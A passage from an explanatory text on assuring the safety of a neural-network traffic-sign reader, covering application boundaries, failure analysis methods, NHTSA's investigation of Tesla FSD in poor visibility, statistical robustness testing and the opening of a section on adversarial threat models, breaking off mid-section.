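No network can read traffic signs in every fog, so the catalog uses the application boundary to separate the disturbances that the network must handle from those that the car must detect. Outside this boundary, the car has to recognise that the network can no longer be trusted and do something safe instead. Poretschkin and colleagues want the boundary to be defined in numbers where possible, such as how much of a pedestrian may be hidden from view.

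Suppose that 100,000 cars have the sign reader and that each passes 10,000 signs a year, which makes a billion signs in total. The provider has these (invented) figures for fog:

| Visibility | Share of all signs | Signs per year | Share misread | Misreadings per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100–200 m | 0.5% | 5,000,000 | 0.4% | 20,000 |
| 50–100 m | 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 5% | 50,000 |
| Under 50 m | 0.02% | 200,000 | 30% | 60,000 |

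The thickest fog affects the fewest signs but causes the most misreadings. A boundary at 100 m is sensible here, because the error rate rises more than tenfold just beyond it. If a fog detector recognises 95% of the cases beyond the boundary and switches off the sign reader, the 110,000 misreadings in thick fog fall to 5,500.

The drawback is that drivers get no speed limit from the sign reader at 1.14 million signs a year, or about 11 per car. A provider could move the boundary to 200 m so that it would not have to prove anything about thinner fog, but the sign reader would then be off far more often. An evaluator should therefore check whether the boundary reflects the risk or only the conditions in which the network passed.

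To decide what the car must detect, the provider has to estimate the damage if the network processes such an input anyway. Poretschkin and colleagues ask for two estimates, one assuming the most harmful output and one assuming a random output. In their example, a network marks tumours in CT scans. In the most harmful output, a tumour is left unmarked, while in a random output the outlines are distorted and only loosely match the scan.

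If a sign reader can output eight speed limits, from 30 to 130 km/h, and snow covers a 30 sign, the most harmful output is 130, and a random output is too high in seven cases out of eight. If snow covers a 120 sign, the most harmful output that is too high is still 130, but a random output is too high in only one case out of eight. The worst case shows how bad things can get, and the random case helps the provider see where harm is likely. Snow might instead make the network read most signs as 80, so neither case is a forecast, which is a further reason to replace the assumption with test results.

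Detection is only useful if the car has a safe response. The catalog distinguishes *fault tolerance*, in which the system keeps its basic functions running through a short failure, from a *fail-safe state*, in which it gives up its function to limit the damage. If spray hides one sign for a moment, the car could keep a limit it recently confirmed. If mud covers the lens, the car should clear the display, tell the driver and stop changing the cruise control's speed. The provider must assign a response to every kind of input the car is supposed to detect, and specify how quickly detection has to work so that, for example, a fog warning arrives before the car accelerates.

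### Where the 0.5% target comes from

Branches, snow or dirt partly cover 2% of the signs that the cars pass. The network misreads 0.5% of these, and the map check catches 90% of the misreadings. (All these figures are invented.) The share of signs that are partly covered, misread and not caught is

$$0.02 \times 0.005 \times (1 - 0.9) = 0.00001$$

or 1 in 100,000. For a single car, that means one uncaught error every ten years on average. For the whole fleet, it means 10,000 a year. Both figures describe the same risk, and a provider who quotes only the first makes it sound negligible.

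To set a target, the provider runs the sum backwards from the harm. Suppose one in ten uncaught errors gives a limit at least 30 km/h too high, the cruise control is on in one in five of those cases, and drivers fail to correct it one time in a hundred. Then 10,000 uncaught errors lead to 1,000 limits that are much too high, 200 cars that speed up, and two that keep going too fast. If the provider can justify two such events a year, it can allow 10,000 uncaught errors, and the highest acceptable misreading rate on partly covered signs is

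$$\frac{10{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000{,}000 \times 0.02 \times 0.1} = 0.005 = 0.5\%$$

This is the acceptance criterion that the provider then has to test. It counts only wrong limits as failures, while the earlier requirement to read 97% of signs correctly in rain and fog also counts missing and late answers.

The target depends on the estimates used to calculate it. If hedges grow in summer and cover 4% of signs, the target must drop to 0.25%. The share of dangerous cases that drivers correct matters even more. If they correct only half, the 200 cars that speed up lead to 100 events a year instead of two, and the target would have to be 0.01%. An evaluator should check the assumption about drivers most closely, because it is convenient for the provider and difficult to measure.

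The allowance of 10,000 errors is also only for partly covered signs. Rain, fog and low sun need their own allowances, and the total must still be acceptable. If the 10,000 errors were split equally among five disturbances, each would get 2,000, and the target for partly covered signs would fall to 0.1%.

The calculation doesn't determine how much harm is acceptable. Poretschkin and colleagues require target values for damage and probability, with a transparent argument that these values are acceptable and fit the ethical and legal framework. They don't prescribe a number, and could hardly do so for systems as different as a robot vacuum cleaner and a driverless car. As a result, two honest providers can derive very different targets for the same sign reader.

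### When the map is wrong about the same signs

The calculation assumes that the map check catches 90% of misreadings on partly covered signs. The provider may have measured the 90% on misreadings of all kinds. If *C* means that a sign is partly covered, *M* that the network misreads it and *U* that the map check doesn't catch the error, the correct formula is

$$P(C, M, U) = P(C) \times P(M \mid C) \times P(U \mid C, M)$$

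The last factor is the share of misread, partly covered signs that the map check misses, which can be much higher than the share it misses overall. Suppose one misreading in six involves a partly covered sign. If the map check catches 50% of those and 98% of all others, it catches 90% overall. The provider's measurement is correct, but the number of uncaught errors on partly covered signs is five times as high as calculated.

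| Misreadings of partly covered signs that the map check catches | Uncaught errors per year | Target needed to stay at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10,000 | 0.5% |
| 50% | 50,000 | 0.1% |
| 0% | 100,000 | 0.05% |

This might happen for ordinary reasons. Small roads where nobody trims the hedges may also be roads that nobody has surveyed for the map. Worse, the carmaker might update its map from its own cars' readings. If a branch makes the network read a 30 as an 80, every passing car reports 80, the wrong limit enters the map, and the map check can no longer detect the misreading.

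When safeguards complement each other, Poretschkin and colleagues require the provider to show that the risk of them failing together is manageable. For the sign reader, that means testing the map check separately on partly covered signs that the network misreads. Building the map from a source that doesn't depend on the network, such as the road authority's records, also reduces this risk.

### Three methods from safety engineering

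Engineers analysed failures systematically long before neural networks were in common use. In *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), a team starts with a system's individual parts and lists the ways each can fail, along with the causes and effects. In the traditional version, the team scores each failure's severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10, then multiplies the three scores to rank the failures.

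The team lists kinds of wrong output, because a network doesn't have parts that break in the usual sense. In 2019, Rick Salay, Matt Angus and Krzysztof Czarnecki proposed a version of this analysis for automated driving that examines the risk from classification errors, including errors under attack. The causes column is the hardest to fill in because networks are opaque.

Multiplying the scores can produce odd rankings. Suppose a limit that is too high scores 9 for severity, 2 for frequency and 4 for difficulty of detection, which gives 72. A missing limit with scores of 3, 7 and 4 gets 84 and ranks higher, although it is far less dangerous. American and German car industry associations replaced the product with a table that gives priority to severity in their joint handbook of 2019. FMEA also usually deals with one failure at a time, so it can easily miss a covered sign that coincides with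 a map error.

A *fault tree* starts from the harmful event and works down through its possible causes. The analyst links causes with AND if all are necessary and with OR if one is enough. The calculation for partly covered signs is a small fault tree with three causes under an AND: the sign is partly covered, the network misreads it, and the map check misses the error. Other disturbances would be further branches under an OR.

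Engineers can often look up the failure rate of a mechanical part, but a network has no single rate because its errors depend on the camera image. The adapted fault tree therefore needs a separate error rate for each disturbance and intensity, and the provider has to measure these rates by testing. Fault trees can handle combinations of failures better than FMEA, but analysts can easily make the mistake of multiplying the rates as if the failures were independent. They can add shared causes to the tree, such as a map updated with the network's errors, but only the causes they have identified.

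*System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is a method for finding accidents that can happen even if every part works. The team defines the losses to prevent and draws a diagram of who or what controls the system and what information each controller gets. For each control action, the team then asks whether harm could follow from not taking it, taking it, taking it at the wrong time, or stopping it too soon or too late. Finally, the team looks for scenarios that could lead to each harmful case.

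In the sign reader's diagram, one control action is "raise the speed". Suppose the network correctly reads an 80 sign that applies only to the neighbouring lane. The cruise control then raises the speed when it shouldn't. A fault tree about misreadings would not include this case. STPA also covers the driver, who may stop looking at signs after a year of correct readings.

Yi Qi and colleagues extended STPA to neural networks in 2023 with a variant called DeepSTPA, which adds data collection and training to the diagram. This can uncover hazards such as a training set with no pictures of snow. STPA doesn't produce probabilities, so it can't yield a target such as 0.5%. The methods work best together, with STPA used to find dangerous situations, FMEA to go through the kinds of wrong output, and a fault tree to quantify the most important ones. None of them can identify which pictures the network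 will misread.

### Tesla's driver assistance in poor visibility

In October 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, began to examine Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", a driver assistance system that relies only on cameras to see the road. The investigation concerns a failure that is partly about handling a disturbance and partly about detecting it. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare, fog or airborne dust.

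When Tesla began replacing cameras and radar with cameras alone in 2021, it introduced software to detect when poor visibility had degraded the system's performance. According to NHTSA, in the crashes it reviewed, this software either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras' view or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers also revealed further crashes of this kind, in which the system had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

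Glare can hide a car from the cameras, and a detector that relies on the same images may fail to detect the glare, much like a map check that errs on the same signs as the network. NHTSA has not established that this was the cause, but an analyst should look for this kind of shared failure when the main function and its safeguard rely on the same sensor.

Tesla began developing an update to the detector in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. The regulator is also concerned about the updated version.

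The nine crashes can't be used to calculate an error rate. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented a uniform search for relevant crashes, which NHTSA believes may have led to under-reporting. There is also no public figure for how often the system drives in fog or glare. In March 2026, NHTSA moved the case to a more thorough stage, an *engineering analysis*, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles and six more incidents that may be related.

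NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a July letter to Tesla, asks for much of what a failure analysis should contain. Tesla must describe the visibility conditions that the system recognises and drives through, those in which it hands control to the driver, and those it cannot recognise. Tesla must also give the time between detection, alert and handover, and the number of cases in which the detector was right or wrong. The letter also asks about a 2024 change that turned one warning from red to yellow and removed its chime.

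NHTSA also says the reported circumstances indicate that drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired the system, or that they were responsible for stepping in. In its letter, it quotes Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, as writing that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", and asks whether this and similar statements are accurate. A provider cannot count on drivers to catch errors outside the system's application boundary if its public statements suggest that no such boundary exists.

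Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to reply. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for eight of the 24 questions to 23 September. By early December, there was no public sign of a recall or an end to the investigation, so the defect remains an allegation. Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, reports that the regulator typically completes an engineering analysis within 18 months, which would mean by September 2027.

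### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Detection can also cause harm when it works. Google developed a neural network that screens photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can lead to blindness. Thailand had about 4.5 million patients with diabetes and only around 200 retinal specialists, so a fast automatic check looked very useful. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that used the system. They found that social and environmental factors affected the network's performance, the nurses' work and the patients.

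Nurses in the clinics had previously assessed the photographs before sending them to an eye doctor for review. Beede and colleagues report that the nurses' ability to assess them varied. An imperfect network could therefore still be an improvement, and a fair analysis has to compare its failures with those of the existing procedure.

The system rejected photographs that were too poor to assess. For the network alone, that is the right response to an input beyond the application boundary, because a wrong "no disease" could lead to a patient losing their sight. But a patient whose photograph is rejected still needs a diagnosis, and may have to travel to one of the few specialists to get it, which some won't do. Counting only wrong diagnoses would miss any harm to these patients, and the provider could make its error rate look better by rejecting more photographs.

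The sign reader's provider has the same problem with the 1.14 million signs a year at which thick fog switches the reader off. If a car passes a 50 sign in fog and the display still shows 100 from the previous sign, the driver sees a wrong limit instead of none. The analysis must therefore include what the car shows after a rejection, and the fog test must check that the old limit disappears.

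## Testing robustness to natural disturbances

The provider's failure analysis set a target that the sign reader should misread at most 0.5% of partly covered signs. Checking this requires a rule for counting errors and enough pictures of such signs that a good result is unlikely to be luck. Rain, fog and low sun need the same kind of test. These disturbances are not chosen to fool the network, so a random sample of pictures with these disturbances can represent what the car will encounter.

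### Real or synthetic disturbances

A test laboratory can wait for fog and photograph signs in it, or take clear pictures and add fog with software. Synthetic fog is inexpensive to produce and can be made at any density. It also allows a direct comparison. If the network classifies the clear picture correctly but misclassifies the foggy copy, the added fog must have caused the error.

Real pictures contain effects that nobody thought to simulate, but test results on them can be hard to interpret. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) tested a Qualcomm system that finds traffic signs with a camera and a laser scanner. Across 221,068 recorded sequences, the system missed 0.49% of the signs. It missed 0.72% in fog and 0.52% in clear weather, but only 0.27% in heavy snow. The researchers' explanation is that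 cars drive more slowly in bad weather, which gives the system more pictures of each sign. The figure for snow thus reflects the drivers' caution as well as the system's robustness, and it might not hold for a driver who doesn't slow down. It also excludes signs that the system found but misread.

Robustness to rare weather is also difficult to test. The recordings include 1,629 sequences in fog but only 27 in thunderstorms and one in hail. The system missed no signs in the thunderstorms or the hail, but Lazar and colleagues rightly treat these results as inconclusive.

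Synthetic fog is never in short supply, but it is only as good as the formula behind it. In real fog, a sign loses contrast with distance. Meteorologists define visibility *V* as roughly the distance at which 5% of the contrast is left, so a sign at distance *d* keeps this share of its contrast:

$$e^{-3d/V}$$

In fog with 100 m visibility, a sign 50 m away keeps 22% of its contrast and a sign 20 m away keeps 55%. Software that applies the same haze to the whole image does not reproduce this difference. Many researchers use the synthetic fog of Hendrycks and Dietterich, which comes from an algorithm that draws random clouds regardless of how far away objects are.

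Synthetic images are best for finding a network's weak spots and deciding what to photograph, but a claim that the network is robust to real fog needs at least some tests in real fog.

### How strong, and in what combination

A test at a single fog density can't show where the errors begin. The provider needs results at several densities up to the application boundary of 100 m visibility, and a few beyond it to see how quickly the error rate rises there.

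Testing a disturbance at evenly spaced levels takes fewer tests than choosing levels at random. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compressed pictures to different degrees and measured how far a network's internal description of each picture moved. Five evenly spaced levels captured almost the full range of movement, while it took about 20 random levels to do the same.

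Many benchmarks grade intensity from 1 to 5, and researchers often leave out the extremes. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, used only level 3 because they considered level 1 too weak and level 5 too strong. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out level 5 because it often hides the object. Leaving out levels is sensible for comparing networks, but a provider can't drop an intensity because the network performs poorly on it. If that intensity occurs in the application domain, the network has to handle it or the car has to detect it. An evaluator should also ask what visibility in metres "level 3 fog" corresponds to, since real fog isn't graded on the benchmark's scale.

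Disturbances rarely occur alone. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) tests sign recognition on Indian roads at night and includes a condition that combines water droplets on the lens, reflections from the wet road and reduced contrast. Testing every combination is not feasible. Ten disturbances form 45 pairs, and with five levels per disturbance, those pairs have 1,125 settings. The provider can use weather records to pick pairs that occur together, such as rain at dusk or low sun on a wet road.

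### What to count

A test should count errors in the same unit as the claim it checks. The claim for the sign reader is about signs read correctly before the car passes them, so a wrong answer in one video frame matters only if it makes the display show the wrong speed limit. A laboratory that scores single frames may report a higher or lower accuracy than the driver gets.

Comparing two accuracy figures can also hide new errors, because newly correct readings offset them. According to *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025), moderate damage to a picture sometimes improves the accuracy of models that process both images and text. Suppose that, in a test on 1,000 signs, fog makes the sign reader misread 30 that it read correctly in clear air and correctly read 20 that it had misread. Accuracy falls by only one percentage point, but the result changes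 for 50 signs, and the 30 new errors deserve a closer look. Synthetic fog makes it easy to compare results for each sign because the same image is available with and without fog.

The provider has to choose between the average and the worst case for natural disturbances too. If a sign may be tilted by up to 10 degrees, the worst-case rule counts it as a failure when the network misreads it at even one angle in that range.

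### The BSI case study on traffic signs

Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues (2021), a team of BSI staff and outside researchers, chose the stricter rule in *Robustness testing of AI systems*. They tested two networks on a public collection of German traffic signs with 43 classes, 39,209 training pictures and 12,630 test pictures. The larger network, pretrained on ordinary photographs, classified 99.0% of the undisturbed test pictures correctly. The smaller one, trained only on traffic signs, reached 97.4%. Training for both networks included pictures with random cropping, rotations of up to 15 degrees and slight colour changes.

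For each kind of disturbance, the researchers fixed a range and looked for a setting within it that made the network fail. The *robustness score* is the share of pictures for which they found no such setting. It leaves out pictures that the network misread from the start, so it is higher than a score over all pictures would be. With an accuracy of 97.4%, a robustness score of 94.7% would mean that 92.2% of all test pictures were correctly read and robust.

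Both networks scored at least 93.9% under random noise, rotation, and uniform changes in brightness and hue. Their training had included all of these changes except the noise. The smaller network, however, failed on more than a third of the pictures when a few pixels could change by any amount. When every pixel could change slightly, the smaller network withstood the changes on about half of the pictures and the larger network on almost none, although the larger one was more accurate on undisturbed pictures.

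In the tests designed for traffic signs, the networks were robust when a whole picture became brighter or darker, but much less so when some parts became brighter and others darker, as happens when a shadow falls across a sign. A provider who tests only uniform changes in brightness could therefore easily overestimate robustness to lighting. The networks' robustness to a single sticker on the sign was very low.

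Combining disturbances usually lowered the robustness score further. The score was 94.7% when the sign was shifted and 93.0% when its size changed, but 85.5% when both happened. At most 5.3% + 7.0% = 12.3% of the pictures failed at least one of the separate tests, but 14.5% failed the combined test. At least 2.2% of the pictures therefore failed the combined test despite passing both separate ones.

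Berghoff and colleagues trained their networks with very limited resources, so they expect carmakers' networks to do better. The scores are also from 2021, so the method is more useful today than the numbers. The researchers sorted the failures by cause and found that the smaller network was especially weak in certain conditions, such as direct sunlight. They suggest adding suitable pictures to the training data. A provider who does this needs new test pictures, because the old ones have influenced the network and no longer provide independent evidence.

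### What the corruption benchmarks show

Much of the published evidence on natural robustness comes from *corruption benchmarks*, fixed sets of artificially disturbed pictures that let researchers compare networks. The standard one was long ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019. They applied 15 kinds of disturbance, including noise, blur, snow and fog, to ImageNet photographs at five levels each. For a disturbance *c*, they added up a network's error rates *E* over the five levels *s* and divided by the sum for AlexNet, an older network:

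$$CE_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The *mean corruption error* is the average over all 15 disturbances, expressed as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and ResNet-50, a popular later network, scored 76.7. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, the error rate on undisturbed pictures fell by almost half, from 43.5% to 23.9%, but errors on disturbed pictures fell by only about a quarter. Robustness therefore improved much less than accuracy. Because the score is relative to AlexNet's errors, nobody can compare it with an absolute target such as 0.5%.

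Current networks do far better. *DINOv3* (2025), Meta's report on its vision model, gives ImageNet-C scores of 19.6 for the new model, 24.1 for its predecessor and 30.0 for the competing SigLIP 2, where lower is better. SigLIP 2 was slightly more accurate on undisturbed pictures, at 89.1% against 88.4% for DINOv3, so a buyer who looked only at ordinary accuracy would have picked the less robust model. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) likewise cites a benchmark of 14 disturbances in which accuracy and robustness were only weakly correlated.

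The meaning of these improved scores is less clear. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) points out that recent models learn from huge collections of web pictures, which already contain blur, noise and compression. A good score may show that a model has met these disturbances before, not that it can cope with new ones. The paper therefore introduces six highly artificial disturbances, such as replacing parts of a picture with small tiles of other pictures, and tests 58 models and 19 people on them. One large model classified 99.8% of the undisturbed pictures correctly but only 24.6% of those covered with pieces of other pictures. Still, the best models matched or beat the best human participants, which would have been surprising a few years earlier.

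A network that reads signs can be trained on foggy pictures and still be fairly tested on fog, because the provider wants it to read signs in fog, however it learned to. Training on fog is a problem only if the provider draws conclusions about disturbances that weren't in the training data, or if the same software generated the fog in the training and test pictures. In the second case, the network may have learned to handle the software's fog rather than real fog.

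ImageNet-C is still in use. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), for example, tests on it and on two newer collections that add 10 and 12 synthetic disturbances. Other benchmarks use pictures with real difficulties. *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on traffic signs from around the world in 454 categories. The best model classified 95.3% of all test pictures correctly, and 93.1% of those smaller than 30 by 30 pixels, which is how distant signs often look. ResNet-50's accuracy dropped from 92.6% on all pictures to 87.7% on the small ones. These figures are for single pictures and include many rare signs, so a system that reads only speed limits from video could do much better.

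Agnihotri and colleagues directly tested whether a network's results on synthetic disturbances predict its results on real ones. They took networks that label every pixel in a street scene as road, car, sign and so on, and compared their results on the 15 synthetic disturbances with their results on real photographs taken at night or in fog, rain or snow. A correlation of 1 would mean the synthetic results perfectly predict the differences between networks on the real photographs.

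| Synthetic disturbance | Real condition | Correlation across networks |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All real conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Changed brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Synthetic frost predicted the results in real fog better than synthetic fog did. The researchers conclude from the overall correlation that there is no need to photograph real disturbances, but that conclusion is too strong for a robustness claim. A correlation shows only that networks that do better on synthetic pictures also tend to do better on real ones. Even with a perfect correlation, every network could make three times as many errors in real fog as in synthetic fog. Synthetic tests can therefore rank networks, but they can't show that a network misreads at most 0.5% of signs under real disturbances.

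### How many signs are enough

*Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Austrian testing company TÜV AUSTRIA audits AI systems. The audit requires a statistical definition of the application domain, a minimum performance level based on risk, and a statistical test on independent samples from that domain. The test is mathematically simple as long as each sign counts as an independent case.

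If the network misreads *k* of *n* signs, the observed error rate is *k*/*n*, but the true rate may be higher. The exact *Clopper–Pearson* upper bound is the rate *p* at which a result this good, with *k* errors or fewer, would have a probability of only 5%:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\,p^{\,i}\,(1-p)^{n-i} = 0.05$$

The provider can then state with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than *p*. If there are no errors, the equation becomes much simpler:

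$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation on the right is the *rule of three*. It works well for large *n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For the target of 0.5%, the rule gives about 600 signs, and the exact formula gives 598.

| Signs tested | Errors | Upper bound at 95% confidence | Supports the 0.5% target? |
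|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 1.5% | No |
| 598 | 0 | 0.5% | Yes |
| 947 | 1 | 0.5% | Yes |
| 2,000 | 4 | 0.46% | Yes |
| 2,000 | 5 | 0.52% | No |

A perfect result on 200 signs is thus weaker evidence of a low error rate than four errors in 2,000. If each of the 27 thunderstorm sequences in the Qualcomm test counted as one independent case, the upper bound on the error rate would be about 10.5%. For the single hail sequence, it would be 95%.

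With the smallest test, a provider can fail even if its network easily meets the requirement. A network that misreads 0.1% of signs, a fifth of the allowed rate, has a 45% chance of making at least one error in 598 signs and failing. If the provider tests 2,000 signs and allows up to four errors, the same network passes about 95% of the time.

The provider must choose the number of signs before testing. Suppose it tests 598 signs, finds one error, and then adds 349 signs, hoping to reach 947 with no further error. Both rows in the table are correct for a test of fixed size, but with two attempts, a network with a true error rate of 0.5% has a 7.6% chance of passing, not 5%. An evaluator can use a dated test plan to rule out that the provider added signs after seeing the first result.

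Making several claims also raises the risk of error. If ten independent tests each have a 5% chance of passing a network that just misses the target, the chance that at least one test does so is about 40%. For 95% confidence that all ten claims hold, the provider can divide the 5% by ten and require 99.5% confidence for each claim, which raises the number of error-free signs needed per claim from 598 to about 1,060. This correction is essential if the provider may drop the claims that failed and advertise the rest. If the provider instead commits to releasing the sign reader only when all ten tests succeed, 598 signs per test are enough for the release decision, because a network that misses any target has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that target.

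### When 2,000 pictures are really 40 signs

The formulas assume independent results, which repeated pictures of the same sign don't provide. A common approximation is to divide the number of pictures by

$$1 + (m-1)\,r$$

where *m* is the number of pictures per sign and *r* is the correlation between their results. If *r* is 0, every picture counts in full. If *r* is 1, all the pictures of a sign count as one.

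If a test set contains 50 video frames of each of 40 signs, and the correlation *r* between frames of the same sign is 0.9, the divisor is 1 + 49 × 0.9 = 45.1. The 2,000 pictures are then equivalent to only about 44 independent ones, so the extra frames add almost no information. If the network makes no errors, the upper bound on its error rate is about 6.5%, compared with 0.15% for 2,000 different signs. Because *r* is hard to estimate when there are few errors, it is safest to count each sign once.

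The well-known German traffic sign collection in the BSI case study contains 30 pictures of each physical sign, so its 12,630 test pictures show only 421 signs. Altered copies cause the same problem, since ten versions of one photograph with different synthetic fog still show only one sign. Copies of a training picture can also end up in the test set. Zhao and colleagues prevented this by keeping each original picture and all its altered copies on the same side of the split.

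Signs can also be related because they were photographed in the same conditions. A laboratory that photographs 2,000 different signs on one foggy morning has tested only one instance of fog, so it should spread the work over many days and places.

No correction can make up for a sample from the wrong source. If every picture comes from Bavaria, or from a fog simulator, the upper bound holds only for pictures from that source. The 95% confidence level accounts for an unlucky selection of signs, but not for a systematic difference between the test and the road.

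### Failure rates too low to test

An ordinary test can measure an error rate of 0.5%, but the harm that such errors can cause is much rarer. The provider's calculation allowed two cars a year to keep going too fast because of a covered sign, out of a billion signs that the fleet passes each year. To show directly that the rate is this low, the cars would have to pass 1.5 billion signs without such an event, according to the rule of three. That would take all 100,000 cars 18 months, so the provider could not complete the test before selling the system.

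Researchers in other fields found long ago that showing by testing alone that failures are very rare can take impractically long. In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA examined software for which even one failure in a billion hours is too many. Showing such a rate with 95% confidence takes about three billion hours without failure, or some 340,000 years for a single computer. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, did a similar calculation for self-driving cars. American roads saw 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles at the time. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they are no worse, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night. Strictly speaking, the count would start again with each new software version.

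Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini also described this limit in 1993. If a system has run for some time without failing and nothing else is known about it, it has only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. So a sign reader that has read 598 signs without error has roughly a 50% chance of making at least one error on the next 598.

The obvious reply is that something else usually *is* known. The provider may have results from an earlier version, simulations and a thorough review of the training data. Bayesian statistics can include such evidence as a probability before the test. Suppose that it justifies an 80% probability that the true error rate is 0.1%, and leaves 20% for a rate of 0.5%. After *n* error-free signs, the probability of the higher rate is

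$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.995^n}{0.2 \times 0.995^n + 0.8 \times 0.999^n}$$

With a starting value of 80%, the probability that the rate is too high falls below 5% after 389 signs. If the earlier evidence justifies only 60%, it takes 633. The number of signs therefore depends heavily on the starting value, which the provider has an interest in setting high. Neither number is strictly comparable with the 598 of the ordinary test, where the 5% is the chance of passing a bad network. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that earlier evidence helps, but doubted that it could justify claims of extremely low failure rates.

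System design can reduce the amount of testing needed, because it lets the provider break a rare event into more common parts. This works well for partly covered signs, which make up 2% of all signs. A test car would have to pass about 29,900 signs in ordinary driving to encounter 598 covered ones. If the provider sends people out to find covered signs, it needs only the 598.

It works less well for the map check. Suppose the provider wants to show that at most 0.05% of covered signs are both misread by the network and missed by the map check. A direct test needs 5,990 signs without such an event. The provider could instead show that the network misreads at most 0.5% of covered signs and that the map check misses at most 10% of those misreadings. For 95% confidence in both together, this takes 736 signs without a misreading and 36 misreadings, all of which the map check catches. But if the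 network misreads one covered sign in 200, the provider needs about 7,200 signs to collect 36 misreadings, which is more than the direct test needs.

The provider could save this effort by feeding the map check random wrong limits, but this would assume that the check catches the network's real misreadings equally well. Butler and Finelli made the same objection to running several separately written programs side by side, because showing that the programs fail independently takes a test as long as the one they were meant to replace. A map built from the road authority's records gives the provider a good reason to expect the map check and the network to fail independently. The strength of that reason is a matter of judgement, because the provider cannot afford enough test pictures to settle it.

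## Testing robustness to deliberate attacks

If the sign reader gets 598 randomly chosen covered signs right, that is good evidence that it can handle branches and snow, but poor evidence that it can withstand an attacker, who can search for the rare sticker design that makes it read a 30 as an 80. A test against attacks must therefore search for harmful alterations too, and the provider must first decide what kind of attacker to imitate.

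### The threat model

A *threat model* states what an attacker is assumed to want, know and be able to change. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue that a robustness claim without a threat model is often either impossible to refute or trivially false. The provider could dismiss any successful attack as outside the claim's scope, and an attacker without limits could defeat a sign classifier by painting over the sign. It also helps to state the attacker's resources.

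| Part | Threat model for the sign reader (invented) |
|---|---|
| Goal | The car reads a limit at least 30 km/h too high |
| Knowledge | Everything about network version 4.2, including its weights |
| Permitted change | Stickers on up to 5% of the sign's face, with the limit still obvious to a person |
| Cost | Three months' work by one specialist with a car to experiment on |

The attacker's goal determines which errors count as successful attacks. Here, a sticker that makes the network read an 80 sign as a 30 does not count, although it could cause a rear-end collision. To claim robustness against such errors as well, the provider needs a second threat model and a second test.

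The assumption that the attacker knows the weights follows *Kerckhoffs's principle*, which security engineers have used since the 19th century. The principle is to assume that an attacker knows how a system works. Carlini and colleagues let a defender rely on a secret only if the defender can easily replace it and nobody can work it out by querying the system. The sign reader's weights don't meet the first condition, because they are in 100,000 cars and replacing them means training and testing a new network. BSI recommends testing with both a fully informed attacker and one who knows nothing at the start, since attackers often learn details over time. It also rates unlimited queries as a high risk, and anyone who buys the car can show it as many printed signs as they like.

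The limits assumed for an attacker should reflect serious constraints, such as access to a car or the risk of getting caught. Computing time is rarely one of them because, as Carlini and colleagues point out, hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 steps of a search but not 1,000.

### Easier ways to fool the car

Attackers can cause harm without knowing anything about neural networks. To make cars speed past a school, someone can remove the 30 sign or put up a stolen 80 sign, which will also fool human drivers. A more ambitious attacker might tamper with the digital map or a software update and reach the whole fleet at once. Berghoff and colleagues stress that the network is only one part of a larger IT system, and that attackers can exploit classical weaknesses in the other parts. They recommend combining protective measures at several levels, because a determined attacker may get around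 any single defence of the network.

Carlini and colleagues note that attackers may have little financial reason to harm self-driving cars, although altered road signs are a common example in research on adversarial attacks. Attacks on a network are more likely when a wrong output earns the attacker money, the input is a file, and failed attempts carry no penalty. Spam filters and malware detectors meet all three conditions. The sign reader meets none of them very well, so its provider should probably secure the map and the software updates first.

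The provider still has two reasons to test against stickers on road signs. First, if one design works, people can copy it and use it against every car with the same network, and drivers may not notice anything odd about the sign. Second, a worst-case search can find weaknesses that matter even without an attacker but are too rare to show up in random trials. If a thorough search finds none, that is also reassuring about accidents. However, a network that fails under every attack can still work well in ordinary noise.

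### Searching for the most harmful alteration

Testers treat the search as an optimisation problem. They choose a *loss* *L*, a number that rises as the network's output gets further from the right answer *y*, and look for the permitted alteration δ that raises it most:

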